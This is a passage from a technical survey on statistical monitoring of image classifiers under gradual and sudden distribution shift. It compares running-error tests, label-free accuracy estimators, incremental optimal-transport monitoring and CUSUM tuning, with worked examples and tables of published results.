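For m = 10,000, setting the increase in running error equal to 5 points gives t² = 5,000 · (10,000 + t), whose positive solution is t = 10,000. The running error therefore reaches the tolerance only at the end of the decline, when the current error has risen by the full 20 points. After a sudden rise of 20 points, the running error increases by 20t / (m + t), which reaches 5 at t = m/3, or about 3,333 images.

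The table adds a longer clean phase and assumes that the error stays 20 points higher after the decline ends. Both columns count images from the start of the shift and leave out statistical uncertainty.

| Clean images before the shift | Running error passes tolerance, slow decline | Running error passes tolerance, sudden rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | at once |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,333 |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 13,333 |

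The running error passes the tolerance when extra errors exceed 5% of all images monitored, so 10,000 clean images before a shift raise the number of extra errors allowed by 500. In the second row, the classifier has made 1,000 extra errors when the running error passes the tolerance under the slow decline, and 667 under the sudden rise. The slow decline therefore causes 1.5 times as many extra errors before an alarm is due, although it takes three times as many images after the shift begins to reach that point.

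Small losses in accuracy can go undetected far longer. If the error suddenly rises by 6 points after 10,000 clean images and stays there, it exceeds the tolerance immediately, but the running error takes another 50,000 images to do so.

Statistical uncertainty adds to these delays. With a margin of 2.5 points on the source error, the running error must rise by 7.5 points instead of 5. If the shift starts after 10,000 clean images, the running error crosses the threshold after 14,000 shifted images instead of 10,000 for the slow decline, and after 6,000 instead of 3,333 for the sudden rise. The margin on the lower bound adds further delay.

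None of this contradicts the guarantee, because the null hypothesis is that the average error has stayed within the tolerance, which is true for most of the slow decline. The average is useful to an operator who wants to limit total mistakes, but not to one who needs to know whether today's predictions are reliable.

### Windows and restarted tests

The simplest remedy is to average over only the latest images. In the worked example, an average over the last 1,000 images lags 500 images behind the stream, so it should pass the tolerance about 3,000 images into the decline, however long the clean phase was. An average over the last 200 images should pass it after about 2,600.

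Shorter windows cause more false alarms. Suppose the classifier's clean error rate is 24%, its developers know this figure exactly, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the window's error rate is more than 5 points higher. With 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and roughly one clean window in 10,000 triggers an alarm. With 200 images, the standard error is 3 points, and about one clean window in 20 does. False alarms are even more common when a shift raises the true error rate by slightly less than the 5-point tolerance. If it rises by 4 points, about a quarter of 1,000-image windows trigger an alarm. Adding a safety margin prevents most of these false alarms but delays correct alarms.

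Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another remedy, which is to start a new test at every image and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. A test that starts near the beginning of the decline has no clean phase to dilute its average. However, running so many tests weakens the guarantee. A single test has a probability of at most δ of ever raising a false alarm, whereas the restarted tests only guarantee an average of at least 1/δ images before a false alarm.

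With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed average time to a false alarm is only 20 images, which is too short to be useful. Guaranteeing an average of 10,000 images requires δ = 0.0001. A betting test's wealth must then reach 10,000 instead of 20, which takes about three times as much log-wealth. The true average is usually longer than the guaranteed minimum, so a tester who measures it on long clean streams may be able to use a larger δ. Restarting also can't correct an upper bound on the source error that is too low, because all the restarted tests share that bound.

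Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, change the hypothesis itself. Their null hypothesis states that the error probability is acceptable at every step, so good performance in the past can't excuse poor performance now. Let r be the highest acceptable error rate, and let z be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. Each labelled image multiplies the monitor's imaginary wealth by

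1 + λ(z − r),

where the bet λ is between 0 and 1/r. The monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/δ, with the same kind of false-alarm guarantee as a conformal test martingale.

Even so, the clean phase can delay detection. With a fixed bet, wealth shrinks while the classifier is doing well and has to recover before it can trigger an alarm. Timans and colleagues show that the worst-case delay after a sudden shift grows in proportion to the length of the clean phase. Their experiments use an adaptive bet, which is zero whenever the average of past errors is below r. This protects the wealth, but if the average covers the whole history, the clean phase again delays detection. In the worked example with 10,000 clean images and r set to the source error plus the tolerance, steady betting would not begin until about 10,000 images into the decline.

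They therefore also use a sliding window, which makes the monitor respond faster but, as they point out, raises the chance of a false alarm. One of their tests, which resembles a rising-share stream, mixes a growing proportion of digit photographs into the CIFAR-10 images and monitors how often a detector confuses the two. Another uses satellite images from successive years, in which land use gradually changes. In both tests, the betting monitor had the shortest delays of the methods with a false-alarm guarantee. A plain running average without a safety margin was faster but raised too many false alarms. Neither test used image corruption.

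### Late and partial labels

Correct labels often arrive after the prediction, for instance when an inspector checks a day's production overnight. The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas also works with labels that arrive late or in batches. Its guarantee against false alarms still holds, but the alarm is delayed by the length of the wait. During the slow decline in the worked example, the error rate rises by another 2 points for every 1,000 images of waiting. After the sudden rise, the error rate stays the same during the wait, but the classifier makes 200 extra errors per 1,000 images.

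An operator can also label only a sample. If every image is equally likely to be selected, the expected running error and the crossing points in the table are the same as with full labelling, but the margins shrink more slowly because there are fewer labels. A biased sample is a more serious problem. For example, if customers return only the worst products and the operator labels only those, the measured error is a poor guide to the error on the rest.

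### Estimating errors without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts the size of the classifier's error on each input. In their tests on tabular data, this model explained less than 30% of the variation in error size, so they use it only to separate likely large errors from small ones.

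The method first chooses two thresholds on labelled source data, one for the true error and one for the predicted error. Among the pairs for which at most 20% of flagged cases are false alarms, it picks the pair that catches the largest share of the truly large errors. After deployment, the monitor tracks the proportion of inputs it flags and subtracts the proportion it wrongly flagged on the source data. This gives a lower estimate of the proportion of large errors, which a confidence sequence turns into a bound that holds at all times.

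The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the proportion of inputs the monitor flags despite their small error is, on average, no higher in deployment than on the source data. Amoukou and colleagues found that this held in about half of their tests, and that the violations in the other half were often below one percentage point. Image corruption could well cause larger violations. For example, the second model may rate a slightly blurred image of a toucan as risky even though the classifier still labels it correctly.

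In a test on photographs of faces, the classifier was weak on blond men, and after about 5,000 steps the stream began to contain mostly images of them. A monitor that averaged predicted errors raised its alarm long after the same monitor using true errors, but the calibrated threshold made this delay much shorter. The shift follows a smooth curve, but the curve rises from almost 0 to almost 1 within about ten images, so the shift was effectively sudden. For CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images, the researchers removed 90% of one class from the training data and gradually brought it back in deployment. The calibrated threshold again raised the alarm sooner than averaging the predicted errors. These two tests gradually change the mix of classes, and the paper does not test gradual image corruption.

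In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) tested the method of Amoukou and colleagues on a corruption stream. They raised Gaussian noise on ImageNet images from clean to severity 5 and monitored a Vision Transformer, both unchanged and while it adapted to the stream. When they tracked the error rate, the method's lower bound was extremely loose. The bound's assumption also failed as the noise grew, so the false-alarm guarantee no longer applied. The method did better when they tracked a squared loss, which also takes the classifier's confidence into account.

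Schirmer and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no second model. It flags an image when the classifier's highest class probability is low, and it relies on a weaker assumption because missed errors can offset additional false flags. This assumption held throughout the noise stream, and the bound stayed close to the one calculated from true labels. A simpler method that treats the classifier's uncertainty as its error rate detected the decline in only one of four cases.

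The same study includes a stream that starts at severity 5, so it covers the same noise in sudden and gradual form. On the sudden stream, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for the adapting classifiers. For the unchanged classifier, the monitor's assumption failed throughout the sudden stream, although it had held on the gradual one. The sudden stream had no clean phase, so the comparison doesn't test the dilution that causes most of the delay in the worked example.

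Both label-free methods place a lower bound on running error. If their assumptions hold, they can't be expected to raise an alarm before the labelled test does, so they also respond slowly to a slow decline. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection has serious consequences, and suggest guaranteeing only an average time to a false alarm, as restarted tests do.

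### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, the method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids assumptions about the quality of predicted labels by checking them against a small number of true ones. A second network labels all the images. At each step, the monitor then estimates the classifier's error rate as

η · A + (B − η · C).

A is the classifier's error rate on the unlabelled images, judged by the second network's labels. B is its true error rate on the labelled images, and C is its error rate on the labelled images when judged by the second network's labels. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the second network.

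Because the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same distribution, A and C cancel out on average, so the estimate is correct on average even if the second network is often wrong. If the second network makes few mistakes, B and C tend to rise and fall together, so the estimate varies less than B alone and the margin shrinks faster. However, using the second network means the estimate can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and the confidence sequence has to allow for the wider range. An uninformative second network could therefore delay the alarm. To limit this delay, the monitor adjusts η using data from the previous 60 steps.

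Zhang and colleagues tested gradual image corruption by monitoring a network on CIFAR-10-C while raising Gaussian noise from severity 0 to 2. Each step used one labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and a much deeper network supplied the additional labels.

| Event | Step |
|---|---|
| True error passes the alarm threshold | 600 |
| Alarm with labels and predictions combined | about 760 |
| Alarm with labels only | about 800 |
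| Alarm with the label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues | none during the test |

Combining the two sources cut the delay after the threshold from about 200 steps to 160, which saved 40 labels and 640 images in total. A version that used squared loss and took its additional labels from the monitored network itself raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for labels only. The combined method was also faster on a stream in which the severity rose and fell.

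The label-free method succeeded on ImageNet but failed here, possibly because the noise was much milder and the classifier stayed fixed. The method was designed for classifiers that adapt during use.

The improvement shortens only the delay from statistical uncertainty. The combined method still tests the running error, so the second network can narrow the margin around that average but can't make the average rise sooner. If the decline in the worked example follows 10,000 clean images, the alarm would come at least 7,500 images after current error passes the tolerance, even with perfect labels for every image. A window or restarted tests could shorten that delay, and prediction-powered estimates would suit both, because a short window contains few labels. The published experiments don't include this combination.

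## How accuracy estimates without labels behave along a slow decline

Most accuracy estimates that need no labels start from the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class. They use only the current batch of images and some stored clean data. Their error at a given severity is therefore the same whether the stream got there slowly or in one jump, and it depends on how well confidence still matches accuracy. One recent method instead passes labels from batch to batch, so its estimate depends on every step of the decline.

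### Four estimates from one batch

Let q(x) be the classifier's confidence on image x, and A₀ its accuracy on a set of labelled clean images. The simplest estimate, average confidence, takes the probabilities at face value. For a batch of n images it is

AC = (q(x₁) + q(x₂) + … + q(xₙ)) / n.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found this too optimistic on shifted images. They proposed difference of confidences, which starts from clean accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

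DoC = A₀ − (AC of the clean set − AC of the batch).

A more elaborate version uses labelled corrupted images to fit a regression that converts a fall in confidence into a fall in accuracy. Later comparisons mostly use the simple formula. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) is a better source for implementing that formula than two other papers discussed below, which print the clean error rate where A₀ belongs.

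Suppose a classifier has 76% accuracy and 84% average confidence on clean images, and 61% accuracy and 74% average confidence on a foggy batch. Using average confidence as the estimate of foggy accuracy gives 74%, which is 13 points too high because the classifier is overconfident by that much on foggy images. Difference of confidences subtracts the 10-point drop in confidence from clean accuracy, which gives 66%. This estimate is 5 points too high because overconfidence grew from 8 points on the clean images to 13 on the foggy ones. An operator who compares average confidence with its clean value, instead of with clean accuracy, is in effect already using difference of confidences.

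Average thresholded confidence comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It sets a threshold t so that the share of clean images with q(x) > t equals A₀. The estimate for a new batch is then

ATC = share of the batch with q(x) > t.

An image counts as correct if its confidence is above the threshold and as an error if it is below. The entropy of the predicted probabilities can replace confidence as the score.

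Importance weighting reuses the labelled clean images but gives more weight to those that resemble the new batch. With n₀ clean images, and c(x) equal to 1 if the classifier labels x correctly and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

IW = (1/n₀) · Σ w(x) · c(x), where w(x) = P_batch(x) / P_clean(x).

This can work only if the clean set contains every kind of image in the batch, and a clean set has no heavily blurred photographs. Garg and colleagues therefore compare confidence levels instead of images. They sort the clean images into confidence bands, multiply the accuracy in each band by the share of the batch that falls in it, and add the results. This amounts to averaging the batch's confidence after recalibrating on clean images, so it also fails if predictions made with 80% confidence are no longer correct as often as they were on clean images.

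They also prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. Even with complete knowledge of the clean distribution and the new images, a method needs an assumption that determines P(Y | X) for those images.

### The same error by any route

With the threshold and clean set fixed, each of the four estimates depends only on the current batch, so the order of the batches doesn't affect it. A tester can therefore measure an estimator's curve in the same way as the accuracy curve, by running the estimator on the calibration images at each severity. Apart from sampling noise, the gap between the two curves shows where the alarm will occur on any schedule for that corruption.

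For a rising-share stream, the tester needs even less, only each estimator's values on clean images and at severity 5. All four estimates are averages over the images in the batch, so if a share a of the images has severity 5 and the rest are clean, the estimate is (1 − a) times its clean value plus a times its value at severity 5. The classifier from the earlier worked example has 76% accuracy on clean images and 26% at severity 5. If an estimator gives 76% and 46%, it registers 30 points of the full 50-point loss, and the same 60% of the loss at every earlier stage.

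| Stream | True loss at the alarm, with a tolerance of 5 points | Images until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Jump to severity 5 | 50 points | one batch |
| Rising share, 10 points per 10,000 images | 8.3 points | about 8,300 instead of 5,000 |
| Rising share, 10 points per 20,000 images | 8.3 points | about 16,700 instead of 10,000 |
| Rising share that stops at a loss of 8 points | no alarm | no alarm |

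This estimator raises its alarms late in a slow decline because it is insensitive to small losses of accuracy, and during a slow decline the loss stays small for a long time. It would also miss a sudden shift that lowered accuracy by 8 points, so abrupt streams at low severity would reveal the same weakness. A test that only jumps to severity 5 would give the estimator a perfect score.

### Confidence under increasing corruption

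*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) shows that average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy if the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the stream, meaning that a share s of its predictions is correct among images with confidence s. For a batch of n images, the estimate's sampling variance is then at most 1/(4n), which gives a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points for 500 images. The paper also derives a confidence interval for the batch's accuracy, but the interval covers only chance variation, so on corrupted images it could be narrow and completely wrong.

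The theory was tested on a simulated slow shift in which calibration was correct by construction. The share of harder cases rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points, and true accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%. In windows of 100 and 500 predictions, average confidence matched true accuracy on average throughout the shift. Average thresholded confidence increasingly underestimated accuracy, probably because it counts every low-confidence prediction as an error, even though many are correct.

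In a second set of simulations, Kivimäki and colleagues let calibration deteriorate. They used seven standard classifiers on tabular data, none of them a neural network, and recalibrated each one on unshifted data. Across classifiers and degrees of shift, the error of average confidence correlated with calibration error at 0.98 in one scenario and 0.99 in the other. In the worst case, a logistic regression's accuracy fell from 80% to 52% while its calibration error rose from 0.1% to 27%. Average confidence overestimated accuracy by 27 points, nearly the size of the whole decline.

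For images, much of the evidence is older. Kivimäki and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues in which the confidence of most image classifiers became less reliable under covariate shift. In 2022, Garg and colleagues measured the resulting errors in accuracy estimates on ImageNet-C with DenseNet-121, a network from the same period as ResNet-50. The table gives the mean absolute error of each estimate in percentage points, before and after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling is a common recalibration method that divides the network's raw class scores by a constant chosen on clean images.

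| Estimate | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 24.6 | 8.5 |
| Difference of confidences | 13.6 | 7.9 |
| Importance weighting | 13.4 | 10.1 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| The same with entropy as the score | 2.6 | 4.9 |

Before scaling, the error of average confidence is 11 points larger than that of difference of confidences. This gap is roughly equal to the network's overconfidence on clean images, and scaling removes most of it. The remaining error of about 8 points comes from overconfidence that grows with corruption, which a constant chosen on clean images cannot correct at every severity.

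More recent results rank the methods similarly. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested classifiers trained on unbalanced classes against 197 shifts, 190 of which were corruptions of small CIFAR images. The mean error was 4.4 points for thresholded confidence, 7.3 for temperature-scaled confidence and 10.4 for difference of confidences. Combining scaling with a threshold gave an error of 4.5 points, and fitting both separately for each predicted class cut this to 2.9. Separate fitting helps because these classifiers are overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones.

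Thresholded confidence did best on corrupted images but worst in the tabular simulations, so the choice of estimator should depend on a curve measured for the classifier in use. Batch size also matters. Kivimäki and colleagues point out that earlier studies estimated accuracy on thousands of images at a time, whereas a monitor often has only a few hundred.

### Carrying labels from batch to batch

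Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring, the method of Koebler and colleagues, doesn't rely on confidence. It starts with a labelled clean batch and works out which images in each new batch correspond to which images in the one before. Each new batch goes through four steps:

1. The monitor records the network's activations for every image, taken from the layer just before the final classification. It then finds the cheapest way to turn the previous batch into the new one, where the cost of pairing two images is the squared distance between their activations. This is optimal transport, the calculation that also underlies the Wasserstein distance.
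2. The result says how strongly each new image is linked to each previous one. Rescaling the links so that they sum to 1 for every new image gives a transition matrix Mₜ, with one row per new image and one column per previous image.
3. Multiplying the matrices gives Ψₜ = Mₜ · Mₜ₋₁ · … · M₁, which links the new images to the labelled clean ones.
4. For each new image, the probability of a label is the total weight that Ψₜ gives to clean images with that label. The estimated accuracy is the average probability of the labels that the classifier predicted.

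In practice, the monitor adds a smoothing term to the transport problem, which speeds up the calculation and spreads each image's weight over several partners.

If a prediction has probability p of being correct, the standard deviation of its result is √(p(1 − p)). The monitor measures uncertainty by averaging these standard deviations over the batch. When the average exceeds 0.1, the monitor sends half the batch to a person for labeling, starting with the most uncertain images. These labels replace the estimated ones and carry over to later batches.

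Consider three clean pictures of a toucan, a hornbill and a school bus, followed by two batches of duller pictures of the same kinds of subject, in the same order. Suppose the matching gives these matrices:

```
batch 1 to clean      batch 2 to batch 1      product: batch 2 to clean
0.9   0.1   0         0.8   0.2   0           0.74   0.26   0
0.1   0.9   0         0.2   0.8   0           0.26   0.74   0
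0     0     1         0     0     1           0      0      1
```

The top left entry of the product is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The first picture in batch 2 is therefore a toucan with probability 0.74 and a hornbill with probability 0.26.

By now the classifier mistakes the toucan for a hornbill and the hornbill for a toucan. It gets only the bus right, so true accuracy is 33%. The estimate is (0.26 + 0.26 + 1) / 3 = 51%. The uncertainty is (0.44 + 0.44 + 0) / 3 = 0.29, well above 0.1, so the monitor requests labels for half the batch, which rounds up to two images. It picks the two birds, and their correct labels bring the estimate to (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 33%.

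A monitor that skipped batch 1 and matched batch 2 directly to the clean pictures could do much worse. Direct matching uses the same activations as the classifier, so a toucan that the network now misclassifies as a hornbill also lies close to the clean hornbill. If the direct match gave each bird a weight of 0.7 on the wrong clean picture, the estimate would be (0.7 + 0.7 + 1) / 3 = 80%. Batch 1 helps because the toucan was still recognisable in it.

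### The error bound and fading labels

Koebler and colleagues prove that after t steps the estimation error is at most

L₁ε₁ + L₂ε₂ + … + Lₜεₜ.

Here εᵢ is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between the image distributions at steps i − 1 and i. The constant Lᵢ comes from a smoothness assumption, which says that similar images in neighbouring batches have similar labels:

W(Pᵢ(Y | x), Pᵢ₋₁(Y | x′)) ≤ Lᵢ · c(x, x′),

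where c is the cost of pairing the images x and x′. When every image has one definite label, the left side is 0 if the labels agree and 1 if they differ. The constant therefore has to be large if two images with different labels lie close together, as pictures of two dog breeds in dense fog might.

The worst-case error bound grows with every step. If each of 20 steps adds 2 percentage points, the bound reaches 40 points, which is far too loose for setting an alarm threshold.

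The bound also assumes that the monitor knows the distributions exactly. Real batches are small and contain different photographs, so some matches are wrong even when nothing has changed. Suppose that with ten classes, 1% of the label weight leaks to wrong classes at each step, spread evenly. The weight left on the correct label after t steps is

0.1 + 0.9 · (1 − 0.01/0.9)ᵗ,

which is 82% after 20 steps and 20% after 200. A perfect classifier on a clean stream would thus seem to have lost more than 5 points of accuracy by the sixth batch. Rising uncertainty would prompt requests for labels, but those requests would cost money although nothing was wrong. The method therefore needs a test on a long clean stream, and in a slow decline, larger and less frequent batches may work better than small, frequent ones.

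### Results on corrupted photographs

For the ImageNet-C experiment, Koebler and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ten ImageNet classes and applied seven shifts, each over 20 steps, to 500 images. The table gives the mean absolute error of each accuracy estimate in percentage points. "Direct" means matching each batch straight to the clean one, and "with labels" means the incremental method with label requests.

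| Shift | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Importance weighting | Direct | Incremental | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 7.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Contrast | 5.6 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Brightness | 2.6 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Rotation | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.6 | 13.2 | 11.2 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
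| Scale | 8.7 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 11.7 | 21.3 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Shear | 8.3 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.4 | 23.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Translation | 7.9 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Mean | 6.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

The incremental method had the lowest average error of the methods without labels, but it had clearly higher error than thresholded confidence on rotation and importance weighting on blur. Direct matching did worst by a wide margin, so the intermediate batches clearly help.

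The lead over thresholded confidence is only 1.1 points, and more than half of it comes from shear. Without shear, the averages are 5.8 and 6.3 points. On the three shifts that are standard ImageNet-C corruptions (blur, contrast and brightness), they are 4.0 and 5.1. The paper gives no error bars for this experiment, so a difference this small could depend on which photographs were sampled.

The same photographs probably appeared at every step, since ImageNet has 50 validation images per class and ten classes supply exactly 500. If so, the matching was easier than it would be in deployment, because an image's closest match was often its own slightly less corrupted copy, which an operator would not have.

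Label requests reduced the average error by about a tenth, although they made the estimate for contrast slightly worse. The last column can't be compared fairly with the others because a request covers half the batch. An operator who labelled 250 of 500 images at random could estimate accuracy from those labels alone, with a standard error of about 2.7 points at 76% accuracy.

An average error of 5.4 points is also about as large as the 5-point tolerance used in earlier examples. When accuracy falls by 10 points per 10,000 images, an estimate that is 5.4 points too high delays the alarm by 5,400 images, and one that is 5.4 points too low triggers a false alarm on clean images. The experiment measured only estimation errors, so it doesn't show how often either would happen.

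### Rotated digits and changing labels

The incremental method has a much larger lead on handwritten digits. Koebler and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 180 degrees over 20 steps. The mean absolute error was 9.9 points for the incremental method, 21.9 for direct matching and 48.4 for thresholded confidence. Requesting labels lowered the incremental method's error to 7.2. When the digits changed size instead, the errors were 4.4 points for the incremental method and 17.6 for thresholded confidence.

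Rotation is not a pure covariate shift, because it also changes the correct label for a given picture during the stream. A 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6. A classifier that confidently answers "9" is scored as wrong, and no estimate based on the current batch alone could detect the error. The incremental method can detect it because it tracked the 6 as it turned. Part of the method's lead therefore comes from a change in P(Y | X), which dust on a lens doesn't cause.

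The chain of matches can also break. On artificial two-dimensional data made of rotating clusters, the incremental method's error was about 29 points with each of three classifiers. The other estimates were off by 42 to 49 points, but 29 was still far too large to be useful. Requesting labels cut the error to about 3 points. In a related comparison, the method kept uncertainty below the limit with 15 requests in 100 steps, so people labelled 7.5% of the images. Choosing the images at random took 32 to 35 requests.

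### The missing abrupt stream

Koebler and colleagues tested only gradual versions of these shifts, including a real one in yearbook portraits, so their results can't show that gradual shift is harder than abrupt shift for confidence-based estimates. Those estimates would have made the same error on the batch at step 20 if the stream had jumped to it from clean images.

The incremental method is one of the few monitors that should work better on a slow decline than on a sudden one. A sudden decline has no intermediate batches, so the method's first match is the direct match, which had the largest average error in the photograph experiment. Every later batch would depend on that match, even if the images then stayed the same for months. The paper says that the method may not be the best choice for other kinds of shift.

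Two additional runs would measure how much the incremental method depends on the path. Shuffling the 20 batches leaves the confidence-based estimates unchanged, so any increase in the incremental method's error comes from losing the smooth path. Keeping only every second or every fifth batch would show how large a step between batches the matching can handle. This matters in deployment because a camera may be switched off for a week while dust continues to settle.

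### Verdicts on a batch

Some methods test whether a batch is acceptable without reporting its accuracy. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). The classifier's last layer produces a probability distribution over class scores instead of a single set of scores. Drawing from this distribution K times gives K alternative sets of predictions for a batch. The monitor computes how often each set disagrees with the classifier's usual predictions and keeps the highest disagreement rate. It raises an alarm if this rate is at or above a high percentile of the rates from clean batches of the same size.

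Nguyen and colleagues report D3M's detection rates for small batches. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 on which classifiers are slightly less accurate, D3M detected the shift in 40% of batches of 10 images, 45% of batches of 20 and 74% of batches of 50. On tissue slides from a different hospital, the rates were 89%, 93% and 99%. Detectron, an older disagreement method, detected the CIFAR shift in 83% of batches of 50, but unlike D3M, it needs the training data during deployment.

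D3M tests each batch separately, so a series of slightly suspicious batches does not add up to stronger evidence. Testing many batches also makes a false alarm likely. With batches of 50, a decline that takes 5,000 images to reach the tolerance spans 100 batches. At a 5% false-alarm rate per batch, the probability of at least one alarm on a clean stream of that length would be over 99% if the batches were independent. A tester who recorded only the first alarm would credit D3M with detecting the decline early.

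The Suitability Filter (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) predicts the probability that each classification is correct, using a logistic regression fitted on labelled clean data with 12 signals, such as confidence and entropy, as inputs. It averages these probabilities over a clean test set and over the new batch. It returns "suitable" only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that accuracy has fallen by more than a margin m, and otherwise it returns "inconclusive".

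This rule is cautious when accuracy declines slowly. Suppose the tolerance m is 5 points, the test runs at the 5% level, the batch has 500 images and the predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the clean test set is very large, the filter typically stops returning "suitable" once the estimated loss exceeds about 2.8 points. Even if the estimate captured only 60% of the true loss, the verdict would change at a true loss of about 4.7 points, just inside the tolerance. However, small batches often get an "inconclusive" verdict when accuracy is fine.

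On satellite images, with the margin set to 0, the filter never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. This covers about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, none of which used a gradually worsening stream. The formal guarantee again requires good calibration on the new images. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small current sample and adjusting the margin to

m′ = m + (overestimate on the test set) − (overestimate on the current sample).

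If the filter estimates accuracy correctly on the test set but overestimates current accuracy by 4 points, correcting for the error shrinks a 5-point margin to 1 point. During a slow decline, the overestimate may keep growing after the operator has measured it, so the correction needs regular updates. Continuous monitoring also requires a correction for repeated testing, since each new batch adds another chance of a false "suitable" result.

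## How to tune and score monitors on both kinds of shift

Tuning a monitor on a large, sudden shift can make it slow to detect a gradual one, even with a fixed and perfectly accurate reference. This effect is easy to calculate for the cumulative-sum detector (CUSUM) because one of its two settings depends directly on the size of shift the designer expects.

### The cumulative-sum detector

E. S. Page introduced CUSUM in 1954, and factories still use it to control product quality. Let xₜ be the score of image t, measured in standard deviations from the clean average. The sum starts at S₀ = 0, and each new image changes it to

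Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).

The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds the threshold h. On a clean stream, the allowance k lowers the sum by k per image on average, and the maximum keeps it from falling below zero. If the average score has risen by μ, the sum changes by μ − k per image on average, so it trends upward only if μ is greater than k. This version detects only rising scores, so detecting falling ones requires a second sum with the signs reversed.

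The score can be the entropy of a prediction or, if labels are available, 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. Since the sum can't fall below zero, thousands of good predictions don't offset later bad ones, whereas they do in a running average of errors.

A designer who expects a jump of size d sets k to d/2. For normally distributed scores, the evidence that one score x provides for an average of d over an average of 0 is the log-likelihood ratio

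d · x − d²/2 = d · (x − d/2).

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) defines d as the smallest shift that the designer wants to detect quickly. A score above d/2 is evidence for a jump of size d, and a score below d/2 is evidence against it. With k = d/2, CUSUM therefore adds up this evidence, apart from the constant factor d. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that CUSUM is optimal for a jump of 2k. The optimality holds only for a jump of that size, so it doesn't extend to a drift that passes through many sizes.

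### The cost of tuning for a large jump

In the earlier example of slow drift, scores with a standard deviation of 1 rise by 1 over 100,000 images. A designer who tests only the sudden version sees a jump of 1 and sets k to 0.5. With that setting, the sum doesn't start trending upward during the drift until image 50,000, when the average score passes 0.5. With k = 0.05, the trend starts at image 5,000. Random fluctuations in the sum can set off the alarm earlier, so these points are not the detection delays.

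A fair comparison requires the same false-alarm rate for both settings. An approximation by Siegmund, which Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, write out in full, gives the average number of images before an alarm when the shift μ is constant:

ARL = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ = μ − k and b = h + 1.166.

ARL stands for average run length. If Δ is 0, the formula becomes b². Suppose the operator accepts one false alarm per million images. On a clean stream with k = 0.5, Δ is −0.5, so b has to satisfy

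(e^b − b − 1) / 0.5 = 1,000,000.

This gives b = 13.12 and h = 11.96. After a jump of 1, Δ is 0.5, and the average delay is

(e^(−13.12) + 13.12 − 1) / 0.5 ≈ 24 images.

With k = 0.05, the equation for the clean stream is

(e^(0.1b) − 0.1b − 1) / 0.005 = 1,000,000,

which gives b = 85.19 and h = 84.03. After the jump, Δ is 0.95 and 2Δb is 161.9, so the average delay is

(161.9 − 1) / 1.805 ≈ 89 images.

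The approximation appears accurate for normally distributed scores. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, simulated a chart that combines several measurements into one such sum with k = 0.5. For a jump of 1 and one false alarm per 200 observations, the formula gives a delay of 7.34, and their simulation with two measurements gave 7.31.

The formula also helps estimate the alarm time under slow drift. With k = 0.5, the average score reaches 0.2 at image 20,000. The sum is still trending downwards, but if the average stayed at 0.2, random fluctuations would trigger an alarm about every 14,500 images. Adding up the chance of an alarm at each image puts the median alarm at about image 24,000. For k = 0.05, the sum adjusts too slowly for this method to work, so the estimate below is based on how the distribution of the sum changes over time.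 The table also includes an intermediate setting. The extra errors are again based on accuracy falling by 50 percentage points, either over the whole drift or all at once in the jump.

| Allowance k | Threshold h | Delay after the jump (images) | Extra errors, jump | Median alarm, slow drift (images) | Extra errors, slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 24 | 12 | about 24,000 | about 1,400 |
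| 0.2 | 27.1 | 34 | 17 | about 14,000 | about 490 |
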